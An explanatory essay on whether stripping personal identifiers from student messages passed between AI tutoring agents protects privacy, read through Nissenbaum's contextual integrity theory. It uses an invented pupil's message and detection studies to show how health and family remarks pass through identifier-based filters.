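# Contextual integrity and the removal of personal identifiers from student dialogue passed between AI tutoring agents

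## What are tutoring agents, PII and contextual integrity?

An AI tutoring system is software that teaches by conversation. A student types a question or an attempt at an exercise, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) writes a reply. Many newer systems consist of several such programs, called tutoring agents, each of which performs one teaching task, such as giving hints or planning lessons. The agents exchange messages, so what a student types to "the tutor" may reach several recipients. Along with their answers, students mention their names and schools, and occasionally their health or what is going on at home.

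One common protection is PII stripping, in which software detects names and other personally identifiable information (PII) in a message and deletes, masks or replaces them before passing the message on. The recipient gets the teaching content but does not know who wrote it. Contextual integrity (CI), a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum, who works on information ethics at Cornell Tech, casts doubt on whether this is enough to protect the student's privacy. CI defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, and the norms of a social setting such as a clinic, a bank or a classroom determine which flows are appropriate. A message with no name in it might still go to a recipient that those norms rule out. How well the theory supports that conclusion depends on what the agents pass on, what counts as an identifier, and what a norm is.

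### How a tutoring system divides its work

ITAS (Intelligent Teaching Assistant System) is a working example. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026) built it and ran it for one semester in a graduate quantum computing course at Old Dominion University. Five students used it to watch lecture videos, write code in a web notebook and ask questions in a chat window.

The developers divided the work among several agents because of problems with an earlier prototype, in which a single language model planned the lesson, taught it, set the pace and operated the software tools. The model called tools it did not need, skipped ones it did need and strayed from the lesson plan. Errors fell when the developers gave planning to one agent and live teaching to another, but the two agents had no way to share what each had recorded about the student. When several agents divide the tutoring, information about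 the student has to move between them, so the developers added a common database of users, learning materials, interactions and student progress.

The deployed version no longer has that database, and it splits the work by subject matter. When a student asks a question, three specialist agents receive it simultaneously. The Video Agent also gets a time-stamped transcript of the current lecture segment. The Code Agent gets all the student's code and its output. The Guidance Agent gets teaching instructions for the lesson and works out what the student has misunderstood. Each agent fills in a short form of three or four text fields; the Guidance Agent's form has fields for the conceptual gap, a teaching approach and a common misconception. A fourth agent, the Synthesizer, combines the three forms into the reply the student receives, which is one to four sentences long. A separate autograder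 decides whether submitted exercises pass, checking the method as well as the result.

Dividing the work among specialist agents is meant to make the tutor more reliable. An agent that handles only video has no occasion to make up code, just as one that handles only code has no occasion to make up timestamps. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides cite work by Kim and colleagues in which central coordination of specialist agents improved performance by 80.9% on tasks that can run in parallel. Errors grew 4.4-fold with central coordination and 17.2-fold with independent agents. Across 334 chat turns in the ITAS pilot, the developers saw none of the confusions between video, code and concepts that they had feared. They ran no single-agent version for comparison, so the pilot shows that a divided tutor can work in a real course but not whether the division was necessary.

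Within ITAS, the student's own words therefore go to all three specialists, and the specialists' short reports go to the Synthesizer. If a student mentions medication while asking about code, all three specialists receive the remark, though none needs it. The report forms have no field for such remarks, but their fields hold free text, so a model could still copy the remark into one of them.

Student dialogue can also reach another agent by a longer route. ITAS records chat messages, video pauses, code runs and other actions, and a feedback agent answers the instructor's questions about them. When the instructor picks a lesson, a fixed program pulls the relevant records, including the first 300 characters of each chat message, groups them by student under code names and passes them to the feedback agent. A sentence that a student typed to get help with an exercise can therefore be used weeks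 later in a conversation between the instructor and a different agent.

That route had some benefit. When asked about one module, the feedback agent reported that a cluster of students had stopped watching the lecture at around minute 42. All four exercises in the module dealt with single-qubit operations, and the lecture moved on to multi-qubit states at minute 44, so the students had apparently watched only as far as the exercises required. The instructor rewrote the exercises. A ban on sharing student data would have prevented this, which is one reason to prefer a more selective privacy rule.

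### PII, pseudonyms and de-identification

Regulations under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) define PII for American schools. The definition appears in *§ 99.3 What definitions apply to these regulations?* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It includes the student's name, the names of family members, the family's address, and personal identifiers such as a student number, social security number or fingerprint. It also includes date of birth, place of birth and mother's maiden name.

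The U.S. Department of Education's glossary entry *Personally Identifiable Information for Education Records* divides this information into direct and indirect identifiers. A name or an identification number is a direct identifier because it identifies a student on its own. A date of birth is an indirect identifier. Thousands of people share it, but combined with the name of a school it may identify a single student.

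The regulation also has a catch-all that causes trouble for software. PII includes any other information that is "linked or linkable" to a particular student, alone or combined with other facts. The test is whether a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of the circumstances, could identify the student with reasonable certainty. If a pupil writes that she is the only girl on the wrestling team, anyone at her school would know who she is, but an engineer three states away would not. Information also becomes PII when someone requests it and the school reasonably believes that person already knows which student the record concerns. No fixed list of words can capture PII, because the definition depends partly on who sees the information.

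De-identification means removing or altering identifiers until a record no longer points to a particular person. A program can delete a name, mask it with a neutral label such as "[name]", or replace it with a false name. It can also use a pseudonym, a code such as "student 17" that stays the same from one message to the next. Pseudonyms keep messages linkable, so a recipient can tell that they come from the same student whether or not it knows her name. (The FERPA regulation uses "linkable" differently, for information that leads to a specific student.) In teaching, linkability is often the whole reason for keeping records, because a tutor has to connect this week's mistake with last week's to spot a pattern.

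ITAS replaces each student's account identifier with a pseudonym when a record enters the analytics store. The table that matches pseudonyms to students is stored where the feedback agent cannot reach it. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides conclude that the feedback agent needs no PII filter because the data it can reach never contained any. This seems too strong, because a student who types her own name into the chat box puts it in the message text, which replacing the account identifier does not change. Earlier in the paper, they observe that what a student asks or admits to not understanding can be enough to re-identify her. They also acknowledge that records grouped by pseudonym protect students less than pooled figures for the class would, since an instructor could follow one pseudonym through a whole session.

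The regulation also defines "directory information" as information that people would not generally consider harmful or an invasion of privacy if it were disclosed. The eCFR's list of examples includes a student's name, grade level and most recent school. These are among the first details a stripping program removes. They matter for privacy mostly because they link other information to a person, so a name is more sensitive beside a medical remark than on a list of pupils. Stripping removes the name but leaves the remark, and a private remark that remains because it identifies nobody is a residual disclosure.

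In the regulation, "disclosure" covers only the release of PII from education records. Sharing text that contains no PII is therefore not a disclosure, whatever else the text reveals and whoever receives it. This makes removing PII appealing, because the message can then apparently be sent to anyone.

### Lena's message

Lena, an invented 12-year-old pupil, is practising fractions with an AI tutor. She writes, "I'm Lena Okafor from Lincoln Middle. I got 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6 again. I didn't take my pills today."

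The correct sum is 5/4. Lena added the top numbers, 3 and 1, and the bottom numbers, 4 and 2, a mistake that a tutor will want to catch. Her name is a direct identifier and her school is an indirect one. Her remark about the pills is neither, at least for a reader who does not already know her. Pedagogical content includes her pace, her need for help, and what the mistake and its repetition show about her learning.

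A tutoring system could pass her message on in two reduced forms.

| Form | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|
| Version A: name and school masked | "I'm [name] from [school]. I got 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6 again. I didn't take my pills today." |
| Version B: pedagogical content only | "adds numerators and denominators; third time this month" |

Version A is ordinary PII stripping, which leaves the pills remark in place as a residual disclosure. Version B drops both the remark and Lena's own words. It also changes her "again" to "third time this month", a detail her message did not contain, so some program must have kept a linkable record of her earlier attempts.

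Any of three agents might receive either version. The first gives hints inside the same tutor, and Lena is waiting for its answer. The second belongs to a different company and uses student messages to develop products. The third works for her school and recommends which mathematics class each pupil should join. Checking only whether the text contains identifiers gives the same result for all three. Most people would probably want to know which agent was receiving the text before saying whether they minded, and CI is an attempt to explain why.

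### Where contextual integrity came from

Nissenbaum (2004) developed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* in response to surveillance in public. She argued that the leading accounts of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers about street cameras and shopper cards. Someone who divides the world into private and public matters has trouble objecting when a company records what anybody could have seen. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who had argued that social life consists of separate "spheres of justice", each with its own standards for distributing goods. Nissenbaum argued that standards of this kind also apply to information.

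The 2004 version had two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness determine what information is fitting to reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution determine who may pass it on to whom. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives everyday examples. People discuss their symptoms with a doctor and their investments with a financial adviser, but not the reverse. Friends may discuss almost any subject, but a friend who repeats a confidence to someone else breaks a norm of distribution. Breaching either kind of norm violates contextual integrity.

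In another of Zimmer's cases, a doctor may share a patient's symptoms and family history with colleagues to help with a diagnosis, but should leave out the patient's name. The norm of distribution here requires de-identification, so CI is no argument against removing names. The dispute is over whether removing them is always enough, and the old pair of norms suggests why it might not be. It may be appropriate for Lena to mention her pills to a tutor that is helping her, but a separate norm governs whether the tutor may pass the remark on.

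### The four theses

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) restates the theory as four theses. Each builds on the one before, so a reader can accept the first few without accepting the rest.

Thesis 1 is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. "Flow" is a deliberately neutral word for information passing from one party to another, since words like "share" and "collect" carry assumptions. This account gives no special standing to secrecy or to keeping data to a minimum. Nissenbaum argues that people who speak of trading privacy for convenience or security tacitly assume that privacy means stopping information. If an appropriate flow takes away no privacy, there is nothing to trade. For example, the hint agent needs information about how Lena got 4/6, so she sacrifices no privacy when it receives that information.

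Thesis 2 defines an appropriate flow as one that conforms to the privacy norms of its context, or at least does not contravene them. A context is a region of social life, such as education, healthcare or politics, made up of roles, activities, kinds of information and, above all, purposes. Nissenbaum warns against thinking of contexts as places. A pupil's talk with the school nurse, for example, may belong to healthcare even though it happens in a school. Norms are looser than rules. Some appear in statutes and others are unwritten customs. They can be strict or approximate, and they differ between cultures and change over time.

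This sets CI apart from "notice and choice", in which a website publishes a privacy policy and treats a click as agreement. That click is considered sufficient whatever the company then does with the data. CI also requires assessing the content of the flow, so Lena's parents' past acceptance of some terms of service would be one consideration among several.

Thesis 3 gives norms a definite form. A complete privacy norm specifies five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle. In Lena's case they might look like this when the tutor forwards her message to the hint agent:

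- The subject, the person the information concerns, is Lena in her role as a student.
- The sender is the part of the tutor that took in her message.
- The recipient is the hint agent.
- The information type is an error in adding fractions. For her last sentence it is a missed dose of medicine.
- The transmission principle, the condition under which the information moves, might be that it goes on in confidence and only for help with the exercise.

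So one message can contain two information types, and a norm that allows one to flow may forbid the other. The parameters also describe people by role. A norm about doctors, for example, applies to people because they are doctors, with a doctor's training and duties. It is not obvious which human role, if any, a hint agent has.

The transmission principle, the least familiar of the five, sets the terms on which information flows. Examples include consent (the subject's own or a parent's), confidentiality, legal compulsion, sale, and reciprocity. Nissenbaum uses reciprocity to answer the argument that a video camera in the street changes nothing because passers-by could see you anyway. You can see the passers-by too, but you can't see whoever is watching through the camera, so it changes the terms of the flow even if it captures the same information.

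Leaving out a parameter makes a norm ambiguous. Nissenbaum (2025) gives examples from education in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as the 2004 article. Schools must tell parents about their children's academic progress, but Nissenbaum asks whether universities need the student's permission to do so. Sharing the same information with companies raises another question. In two large surveys by Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin, people judged short descriptions of data practices in which the researchers varied the parameters. Respondents showed a nuanced understanding of all five, and the results supported the claim that people interpret incomplete descriptions in different ways. The sentence "our tutor shares de-identified student messages" is incomplete because it gives neither the recipient nor the terms of sharing.

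An analyst can sometimes hold a parameter fixed. In education, for instance, it is usually safe to assume that the subject is a student. The five parameters may also need a sixth. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped to express CI in formal logic, urged Nissenbaum to add how the recipient uses the information, because American privacy rules refer to use so often. By 2019 Nissenbaum was increasingly persuaded. The addition would matter for tutoring agents, since two companies' agents could receive the same words about Lena's fractions on the same terms, one to help her and the other to design a product to sell. With only five parameters, an analyst has to include that difference in the description of the recipient or in the transmission principle.

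### How to judge a norm

So far the theory compares flows with existing norms. Thesis 4 adds a way to judge the norms themselves, based on the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the context.

An analyst first describes the new flow using all five parameters, then looks for an entrenched norm (one already established in that context) and checks whether the flow conforms to it. If it does not, there is a prima facie violation, which means a presumption against the new practice that good reasons can overturn. The analyst then compares the old and new practices on the three layers and recommends whichever does better. Nissenbaum described this comparison in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. But many new flows have no sensible predecessor, and in the 2019 article she allows an analyst to map such a flow and evaluate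 it directly.

Privacy debates usually consider people's interests and general values such as fairness. CI adds a layer specific to it, the purposes of the context, which Nissenbaum illustrates mainly with medicine. One could defend medical secrecy by weighing a patient's embarrassment against an employer's wish to hire healthy staff. Nissenbaum further argues that secrecy serves the purposes of medicine, because patients who fear exposure will lie to their doctors or stay away, harming their own health and other people's. But when a contagious disease is spreading, those same purposes may favour telling public health officials, even if the patient objects.

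Nissenbaum mentions student privacy as a parallel case but does not develop it. The 2025 slides list the purposes and values of education as knowledge, intellect, creativity and fair distribution. It is easy to build a version of the medical argument from these, and the ITAS paper supplies part of it. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides note that students may admit confusions to a tutoring program that they would not admit in a lecture, and that showing instructors raw transcripts under real names could change what students are willing to ask. They present this as a risk, based on a general observation about how people behave when watched, and did not test it on their five students. If they are right, a careless flow of information harms teaching as well as students' feelings.

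An evaluation does not have to end in a yes or no. A norm has five parts, and a designer can adjust one of them, for example by reducing the number of recipients, requiring a parent's consent, or narrowing the information type. Changing Lena's message from Version A to Version B adjusts the information type.

### Is the theory too conservative?

One objection to contextual integrity is that it starts from entrenched norms, even though norms can be bad and new practices can be better than old ones. For example, if only the teacher in a classroom ever learned about a pupil's difficulties, that classroom would have an entrenched norm against most of what a tutoring system does.

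Nissenbaum accepts that always siding with existing norms would be a serious fault, because CI would then block beneficial innovations and could describe norms but not criticise them. She replies that CI only presumes entrenched norms to be right, since they probably represent a compromise among many interests, settled over time, and that the three-layer evaluation can override them. She anticipates the objection that practices often become entrenched because they suit the powerful. She hopes, more than argues, that careful evaluation is as likely as any other method to expose a bad convention.

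This answers the charge of blocking progress. If ITAS's feedback agent breaks an old expectation about who reads a student's questions, its developers can point to the rewritten exercises and argue that the new flow of information serves education better than the old norm did.

The reply handles a second form of the objection less well. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) points out that a technology can reinforce an existing injustice without violating any entrenched norm, so nothing triggers an evaluation. He was responding to Elizabeth O'Neill's proposal to use CI to judge technological change in general, and some of his examples, such as coal plants and the climate, have little to do with privacy, but his point about injustice applies here too. Suppose Lena's school has always let teachers' offhand comments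 influence which mathematics class a pupil joins, and the custom has worked against children with health problems. A placement agent that receives her remark about the pills would be continuing an established practice, so an analyst who only checks for conformity would accept it.

Nissenbaum's theory permits someone to challenge the school's custom. Her definition requires flows to conform to *legitimate* norms, and since 2019 she has allowed an analyst to evaluate a practice without first finding an older one to compare it with. But the theory doesn't particularly prompt anyone to make that challenge. The short procedure in her slides moves on to questions of legitimacy when a practice challenges the norms, or when the norms are unclear, contested or missing, and none of these conditions describes a custom that everyone accepts.

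Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that this problem gets worse over time. He predicts that if courts adopted CI as a legal standard, companies would benefit in the long run. A data practice that survives a challenge can become an accepted norm, and the presumption that once counted against it would then favor it. His argument is a forecast about litigation and isn't based on decided cases under CI. The same shift could happen outside court, though. If every tutoring company sent masked student messages to outside developers for ten years, pupils and parents might come to expect it, and an analyst applying CI would then identify the practice as the entrenched norm.

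When a technology is new, it can be unclear which norms to start from. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, objects to borrowing norms from another context, as Nissenbaum did when she judged web search by the confidentiality rules of libraries. Prégent argues that if norms get their authority from the context that shaped them, they lose it when an analyst applies them in another. Prégent sees no such problem when a virtual assistant enters an existing setting like healthcare, because the norms already in force still apply. By that standard, the hint agent is easy to assess because it operates within a lesson, which already has norms. Another company's product-development agent is harder to classify. It may count as an outsider receiving information from a classroom, or as part of a commercial practice too new to have settled norms. That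 classification determines which presumption, if any, it has to overcome.

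## What does PII stripping remove, and what does it let through?

Most programs that strip PII from tutoring text use a list of identifier types chosen by their developers and treat every recipient alike. SRPG (Semantically Reconstructed Privacy Guard) does this for messages between tutoring agents. Guo and Li (2025) place it between a student agent, which sends the pupil's questions, and a tutor agent, which answers them, so that the tutor agent receives the mathematics but not the pupil's identity. They assume that the connection is unsafe, because somebody may be listening in or whoever runs the tutor agent may search its logs to find out who the pupil is.

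### Masking, reconstruction and fusion

In a mathematics lesson, a personal identifier can also be part of the exercise. Guo and Li give the example of a pupil who lives in Haidian District and has to calculate the distance from there to Chaoyang District. Deleting the place names hides where she lives but also removes information the exercise needs. Numbers cause a similar problem, since "50" could be a room number or part of an equation.

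SRPG processes each message in two parallel streams and then combines the results:

1. Strict masking replaces anything that might identify the pupil, including doubtful cases. A tutor agent that got only this version might see "x + [masked] = 10".
2. Reconstruction starts again from the original message. A language model extracts the numbers, variables, units and logical relations, ignores personal identifiers, and writes the result as a short structured record.
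3. Fusion joins the masked text to the record. In one example, the tutor agent reads that a masked user has a geometry problem, and then gets the facts about the triangle: side AB is 5 and angle C is 90.

Reconstruction restores mathematics that masking removed by mistake, but it requires a language model to read the original message, including the student's name. Guo and Li write that SRPG can do this without access to raw data, yet their formula for the step takes the raw message as its input. They got their best overall score with GPT-4o. If that model runs on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI receives Lena's full message before the tutor agent receives the masked version.

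### What counts as a leak

The privacy goal is I(PII; X̂) ≈ 0, where X̂ is the text that SRPG sends to the tutor agent. The I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells you about another:

I(PII; X̂) = H(PII) − H(PII | X̂)

H(PII) is a reader's uncertainty about the identifiers before seeing the text, and H(PII | X̂) is their uncertainty afterwards. If the difference is zero, reading the text doesn't help anyone guess the pupil's name.

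"PII" in this formula means anything in a set that the developer defines in advance. Guo and Li give names, locations and contact details as examples. Lena's missed pills are not in that set, so revealing them does not count as a leak, whoever reads the output. If the developer added health information to the set, the same output would count as a leak.

Taken literally, the formula is also stricter than the software. The wrestler's remark doesn't name her, but anyone at her school could identify her from it, so the mutual information is above zero. A masking step that looks for names and addresses would miss this. In their experiment, Guo and Li measured how often an attack succeeded, not mutual information. They also express the goal as a near-zero probability of the private information given the output. No filter can guarantee that, because in a class of twenty, a blind guess at the pupil's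 name is right one time in twenty.

The design divides a message into mathematical context, sensitive PII and irrelevant "noise". Lena's remark about her pills is not mathematics and is not on the list of PII, so it must count as noise. SRPG is supposed to reduce noise, but the stated reason is to make the tutor more efficient. The reported measures don't cover whether a remark like hers gets through.

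### The test and its numbers

Guo and Li tested SRPG on MathDial, a public collection of mathematics tutoring dialogues. They used templates to insert made-up names, addresses, phone numbers and school names into what they describe as 2,262 student turns. They compared SRPG with sending the raw text and with three other filters. The first, naive masking, deletes all digits and capitalised words. The second, a plain sanitiser, is a language model instructed to remove private information. The third, EPE-Agent, filters information according to each agent's role.

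| Method | Attack success | Exact match | Key parameters recalled | Feedback quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 0.3333 | 0.4496 | 0.9618 | 3.00 |
| Naive masking | 0.0000 | 0.0222 | 0.0000 | 3.00 |
| Plain sanitiser | 0.0000 | 0.2138 | 0.6933 | 3.00 |
| EPE-Agent | 0.3846 | 0.2479 | 1.0000 | 3.00 |
| SRPG | 0.0000 | 0.1233 | 0.7068 | 3.00 |

The abstract reports that SRPG with GPT-4o reached an exact match of 0.8267, compared with 0.2138 for the plain sanitiser. This looks like a mistake, because the paper's table of language models lists 0.8267 as GPT-4o's score for recalling key parameters and 0.0900 as its exact match. The text also describes a leap in exact match from 0.0872 with GPT-3.5 to 0.8267 with GPT-4o, but the second figure is again recall. In the table, exact match rose from 0.0872 to 0.0900, while recall rose from 0.6311 to 0.8267. None of the seven models scored above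 0.1352 on exact match, so SRPG did worse than the plain sanitiser on this measure whichever model it used.

SRPG has slightly higher recall than plain sanitising, and its overall score is 0.5005 against 0.4899. Reconstruction therefore seems to preserve some numbers that plain sanitising loses, though not always in their exact form. It did not measurably improve privacy, because the attack success rate against the plain sanitiser was already zero.

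Feedback quality is 3.00 for every method, including naive masking, which preserved none of the key parameters. Because the score is the same whether or not the tutor has seen the numbers, it can't be used to judge the quality of the teaching.

The attack results are also hard to interpret because Guo and Li do not describe the attack. The raw text contained the inserted names and phone numbers in full, so anyone reading it should have found them almost every time, but the attack succeeded only a third of the time. Either the attack was weak, or success was defined more narrowly than finding an identifier. The attack also did better against EPE-Agent's output than against the raw text, which is odd because EPE-Agent is supposed to remove information. SRPG's score of zero against this attack is decent evidence that it removes names and phone numbers inserted by template, but doesn't justify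 the paper's phrase "absolute safety".

EPE-Agent was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Shi, Wan and colleagues designed the original for finance and medicine and tested it on synthetic user profiles with 11 labelled fields each (*Privacy-Enhancing Paradigms within Federated Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025). Each agent describes its role, and a privacy agent sends it only the fields that fit that role. For example, a user's investment goals go to the agents that handle market data and risk but not to the one that executes trades. In the financial test with the strongest model, agents correctly refused multiple-choice questions about fields outside their role 97.62% of the time, compared with 15.89% without the filter.

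A tutoring dialogue has no labelled fields, and Guo and Li say that EPE-Agent often let such text through unfiltered. Still, it was the only filter in the comparison designed to send different information to different recipients. Its failure shows that matching roles to fields works badly on free text, but it doesn't show that a filter can ignore who the recipient is.

### Who the students were

In *MathDial* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023), 91 people with teaching experience tutored InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model playing a sixth-grader, so no child wrote the student messages. The model's instructions contained a word problem, a wrong solution and one of six profiles of pupils who struggle with algebra. The teachers rated most of its behaviour as plausible for that age, but Macina and colleagues caution that some kinds of confusion may be over- or under-represented. They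 simulated the pupils partly because recording real tutoring sessions raises privacy concerns.

This is a reasonable way to collect examples of teaching but a poor way to test privacy. InstructGPT has no health or family details of its own, and its instructions did not call for inventing any, so the dialogues probably contain few remarks like Lena's, and inserting identifiers did not add any. SRPG's zero therefore applies only to the kinds of information its developers had decided to look for.

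The simulated pupils also write longer turns than real pupils do. Zent, Smith and Woodhead (2025), in *PIIvot*, compared MathDial with real chats from Eedi, the online mathematics platform where they work. Pupils on Eedi averaged about 4 words per turn, and the simulated pupils about 38. They also report that MathDial contains 2,262 dialogues and more than 29,000 turns, so the "2,262 turns" in the SRPG experiment may be 2,262 dialogues, or one turn from each.

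### Detection errors in real tutoring text

Other developers have worked with transcripts of real pupils, where detectors miss some identifiers and remove some text that is not an identifier. Recall is the share of real identifiers that a detector finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and F1 combines the two in a single score from 0 to 1.

*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 sessions from an American platform, which had already redacted them using Presidio, Microsoft's open-source PII detector, and some rules of its own. Of the 4,648 messages with redactions, 3,015 had lost something that was not PII. The software had apparently mistaken the decimals in the answer to a division for a driver's licence number, and the 180 in a conversion from radians to degrees for a course number. It had also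 missed 159 names. To illustrate the pattern, the researchers made up examples in which Presidio catches "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia". Pupils often don't use capitals in chat.

Because the platform could not share the original text, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to judge each redaction from its context and write a plausible replacement. They checked a sample by hand to refine the model's instructions. On the resulting benchmark, MathEd-PII, Presidio had a recall of 0.747 and a precision of 0.254, and it wrongly marked 3,386 pieces of text as dates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, when told which passages were mathematical, made that mistake 16 times and had an F1 of 0.821, compared with Presidio's 0.379. Identifying the mathematical passages made little difference, since Gemini scored 0.818 with a plain instruction. Nearly all of its improvement over Presidio was in precision. Its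 recall was 0.764, so it missed almost a quarter of the identifiers.

Names can be as ambiguous as numbers. "Riemann" should be kept in "Riemann sums" but removed when it is a pupil's surname. *Redact or Keep?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system for making this distinction. Two small models, trained on tutoring transcripts, propose anything that might be an identifier, and a larger model reads each candidate in context and labels it Redact or Keep. Recall was about 0.98 on both platforms tested. When the larger model searched whole dialogues by itself, its recall on the platform with longer lessons was only 0.474, even after training for the task. The two-stage system runs on a single laptop, so no outside company has to receive the unstripped text.

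Identifiers can also appear in places that SRPG's templates did not cover. For *The StudyChat Dataset*, McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2026) collected 16,851 messages that 203 university students sent to a chatbot during an artificial intelligence course. They read a sample and found that most of the sensitive details were in error messages and other computer output that students had pasted in, which sometimes contained a folder name or a GitHub account name. Their script to remove these patterns and anything that matched the course roster removed 6,413 possible exposures. They found no more in a second sample, but say this doesn't guarantee that none remain.

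### One session at 97.73% recall

Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)*, released 4,654 transcripts from a charity that tutors low-income American pupils online. Their detector had a recall of 0.9773 on 100 transcripts that it had not seen before. This is among the better results for tutoring text, but it is an average over individual identifiers, and what matters to a pupil is whether anything in her session gets through. If a session contains ten identifiers and the detector catches each one independently at this rate, the chance that it misses at least one is

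1 − 0.9773¹⁰ ≈ 0.205

or about 20%.

The chance of missing at least one identifier is much higher in longer sessions. In Zhang and colleagues' test data, dialogues on the platform with longer lessons averaged about 14 turns containing PII. With 14 identifiers, the chance of a miss is 27%. Dialogues on the platform with short sessions averaged fewer than two such turns, and with two identifiers the chance is 4.5%.

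Real misses are probably not independent. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller reviewing models, one of which missed the name Isaac 10 times out of 56 in a single dialogue. If misses cluster like this, they affect fewer sessions but expose more in each. The share of sessions that expose anything ranges from 2.3%, if the detector catches either all ten identifiers or none, to 22.7%, if it never misses more than one per session. The 20% estimate is therefore close to the worst case for a session with ten identifiers.

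A missed identifier does less harm if the software replaces the others with realistic substitutes instead of masks. A real "olivia" stands out when every other name is masked, but a reader can't tell it apart from invented names. Both Kizilcec and colleagues and Zent and colleagues use this method, known as "hiding in plain sight". Zent and colleagues report precision and recall of 0.984 on dialogues. They acknowledge that some real identifiers may remain, and they advise against publishing the labels or the detection model with the data, since either could help someone find those identifiers.

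Each identifier the detector misses is more serious because stripping leaves personal disclosures in the text. If Lena's name slips through once, a reader can connect it with everything else she wrote in that session, including the remark about her pills. Leaving that remark in was safe only if the detector caught every identifier around it.

### Lena's message after stripping

Guo and Li did not test SRPG on remarks like Lena's. Going by its design alone, this is what should happen to each part of her message:

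| Part of the message | Likely result | Kind of content |
|---|---|---|
| "Lena Okafor", "Lincoln Middle" | Masking removes both | Identifiers |
| "3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6" | Masking may remove the fractions, which look like dates; reconstruction restores them | Pedagogical content |
| "again" | Remains in the masked text | Pedagogical content |
| "I didn't take my pills today" | Remains in the masked text | Residual disclosure |

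This assumes that fusion passes on the full masked text, as the formula suggests, but the triangle example reads more like a summary. If SRPG summarised Lena's message in the same way, it would probably drop both the remark about her pills and the word "again", which is how the tutor agent knows that she keeps making this mistake.

Reconstruction could also make the tutoring worse by hiding Lena's mistake from the tutor agent. SRPG's stated aim is to help the tutor agent solve the problem, and a language model with that aim might change her 4/6 to the correct answer, 5/4, which would make the problem easier to solve.

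Naive masking would do worst, because it would delete her fractions along with her name and school but leave in "didn't take my pills today."

PIIvot, the system built by Zent and colleagues, might change the start of the message to "I'm Nina Eze from Jefferson Middle." PIIvot is instructed to preserve gender and ethnic background when replacing a name, so the new name might still suggest a girl from a Nigerian family. The sentence about the pills would not change. A reader would see a natural-sounding message that reports a real missed dose under an invented name.

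The two-stage system should also let the remark through. The larger model's instructions allow it to redact anything that "should be removed for privacy", but it reviews only the possible identifiers that the first stage proposes. Kizilcec and colleagues' detector covers 15 types of PII, from names and ages to fax numbers, but has no type for health or family. They drew partly on the list of 18 identifiers in HIPAA, the American law on health privacy. That list deliberately omits medical facts, because it is meant to let hospitals share medical information once the identifiers are removed.

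None of these systems would be making an error by its own standards, because recall counts only the types of information on the developer's list. A detector with perfect recall could still pass on every residual disclosure in a transcript. Better detection would reduce the 20% risk in a ten-identifier session, but it would still let the mention of the pills through.

### Would a longer list help?

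Some lists do include health. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a paper on chatbots that conduct interviews, has a health category that covers medical conditions and treatment. A detector using that list should mask Lena's last sentence. *CAPID* (2026) adds a test of relevance. When a warehouse supervisor with chronic back pain asks how to reduce fatigue after long shifts, CAPID keeps the job and the back pain because they help answer the question, and masks the person's location and family details. By the same reasoning, the remark about the pills should be removed because it is irrelevant to adding fractions.

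A longer list would therefore have protected Lena here, but it is hard to list everything that a child might confide. The position paper *When Learning Signals Become Safety Signals* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes how a pupil may start with a mathematics problem and go on to talk about bullying, fear of how adults will react, or avoiding school. Besides using their list, the developers of PIIvot ran a separate program to discard conversations that mentioned self-harm, violence and similar subjects before they chose which chats to publish. They also unlinked each pupil's sessions, but neither measure would have removed a mention of a missed pill.

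Some remarks are both private and useful for teaching. Suppose a pupil writes, "I missed fractions because I was scared to come to school." An agent that plans her lessons needs to know that she missed fractions. Her fear might also be a reason to start gently, so it could pass a relevance test. But she may have mentioned her fear only to explain a wrong answer, without expecting the tutor to pass it on.

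## Which privacy norms govern what students say while learning?

A pupil who tells her tutor that she was scared to come to school has probably not thought about who else might hear of it. Most of the norms that would protect her are unwritten. The purposes of education suggest what these norms are, and surveys roughly indicate how far students and parents agree with them. Lawmakers have turned a few of them into rules, but these leave large gaps.

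### Practising without lasting consequences

Learning involves making mistakes in front of someone who can help. If a wrong answer could decide which mathematics class a student joins next year, she has good reason to copy a friend's answer or pretend to understand. Her tutor then has no mistake to correct. Schools have traditionally dealt with this by separating practice from assessment, so that a wrong answer loses marks in an exam but has no lasting effect in an exercise. Nissenbaum defends medical secrecy with the same reasoning.

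MacCarthy (2014), in *Student Privacy*, a paper on software that predicts how students will do, describes three norms that already apply to information in schools:

- Educational purpose: students reveal things to teachers in order to be taught, and other institutions have little or no claim on that information.
- Collection limitation: educators get only the information that is relevant to education.
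- Parental consent and access: parents agree to the use of their child's records and can see them.

The educational purpose norm rules out sending Lena's message, with or without her name, to a company that wants to develop products. The collection limitation norm probably rules out sending the remark about her pills to the hint agent, which does not need it. None of the three norms clearly prohibits the school's placement agent from using her mistakes in fractions, since choosing a mathematics class is an educational purpose. An objection to that use has to rest on the separation of practice and assessment, which is not on the list.

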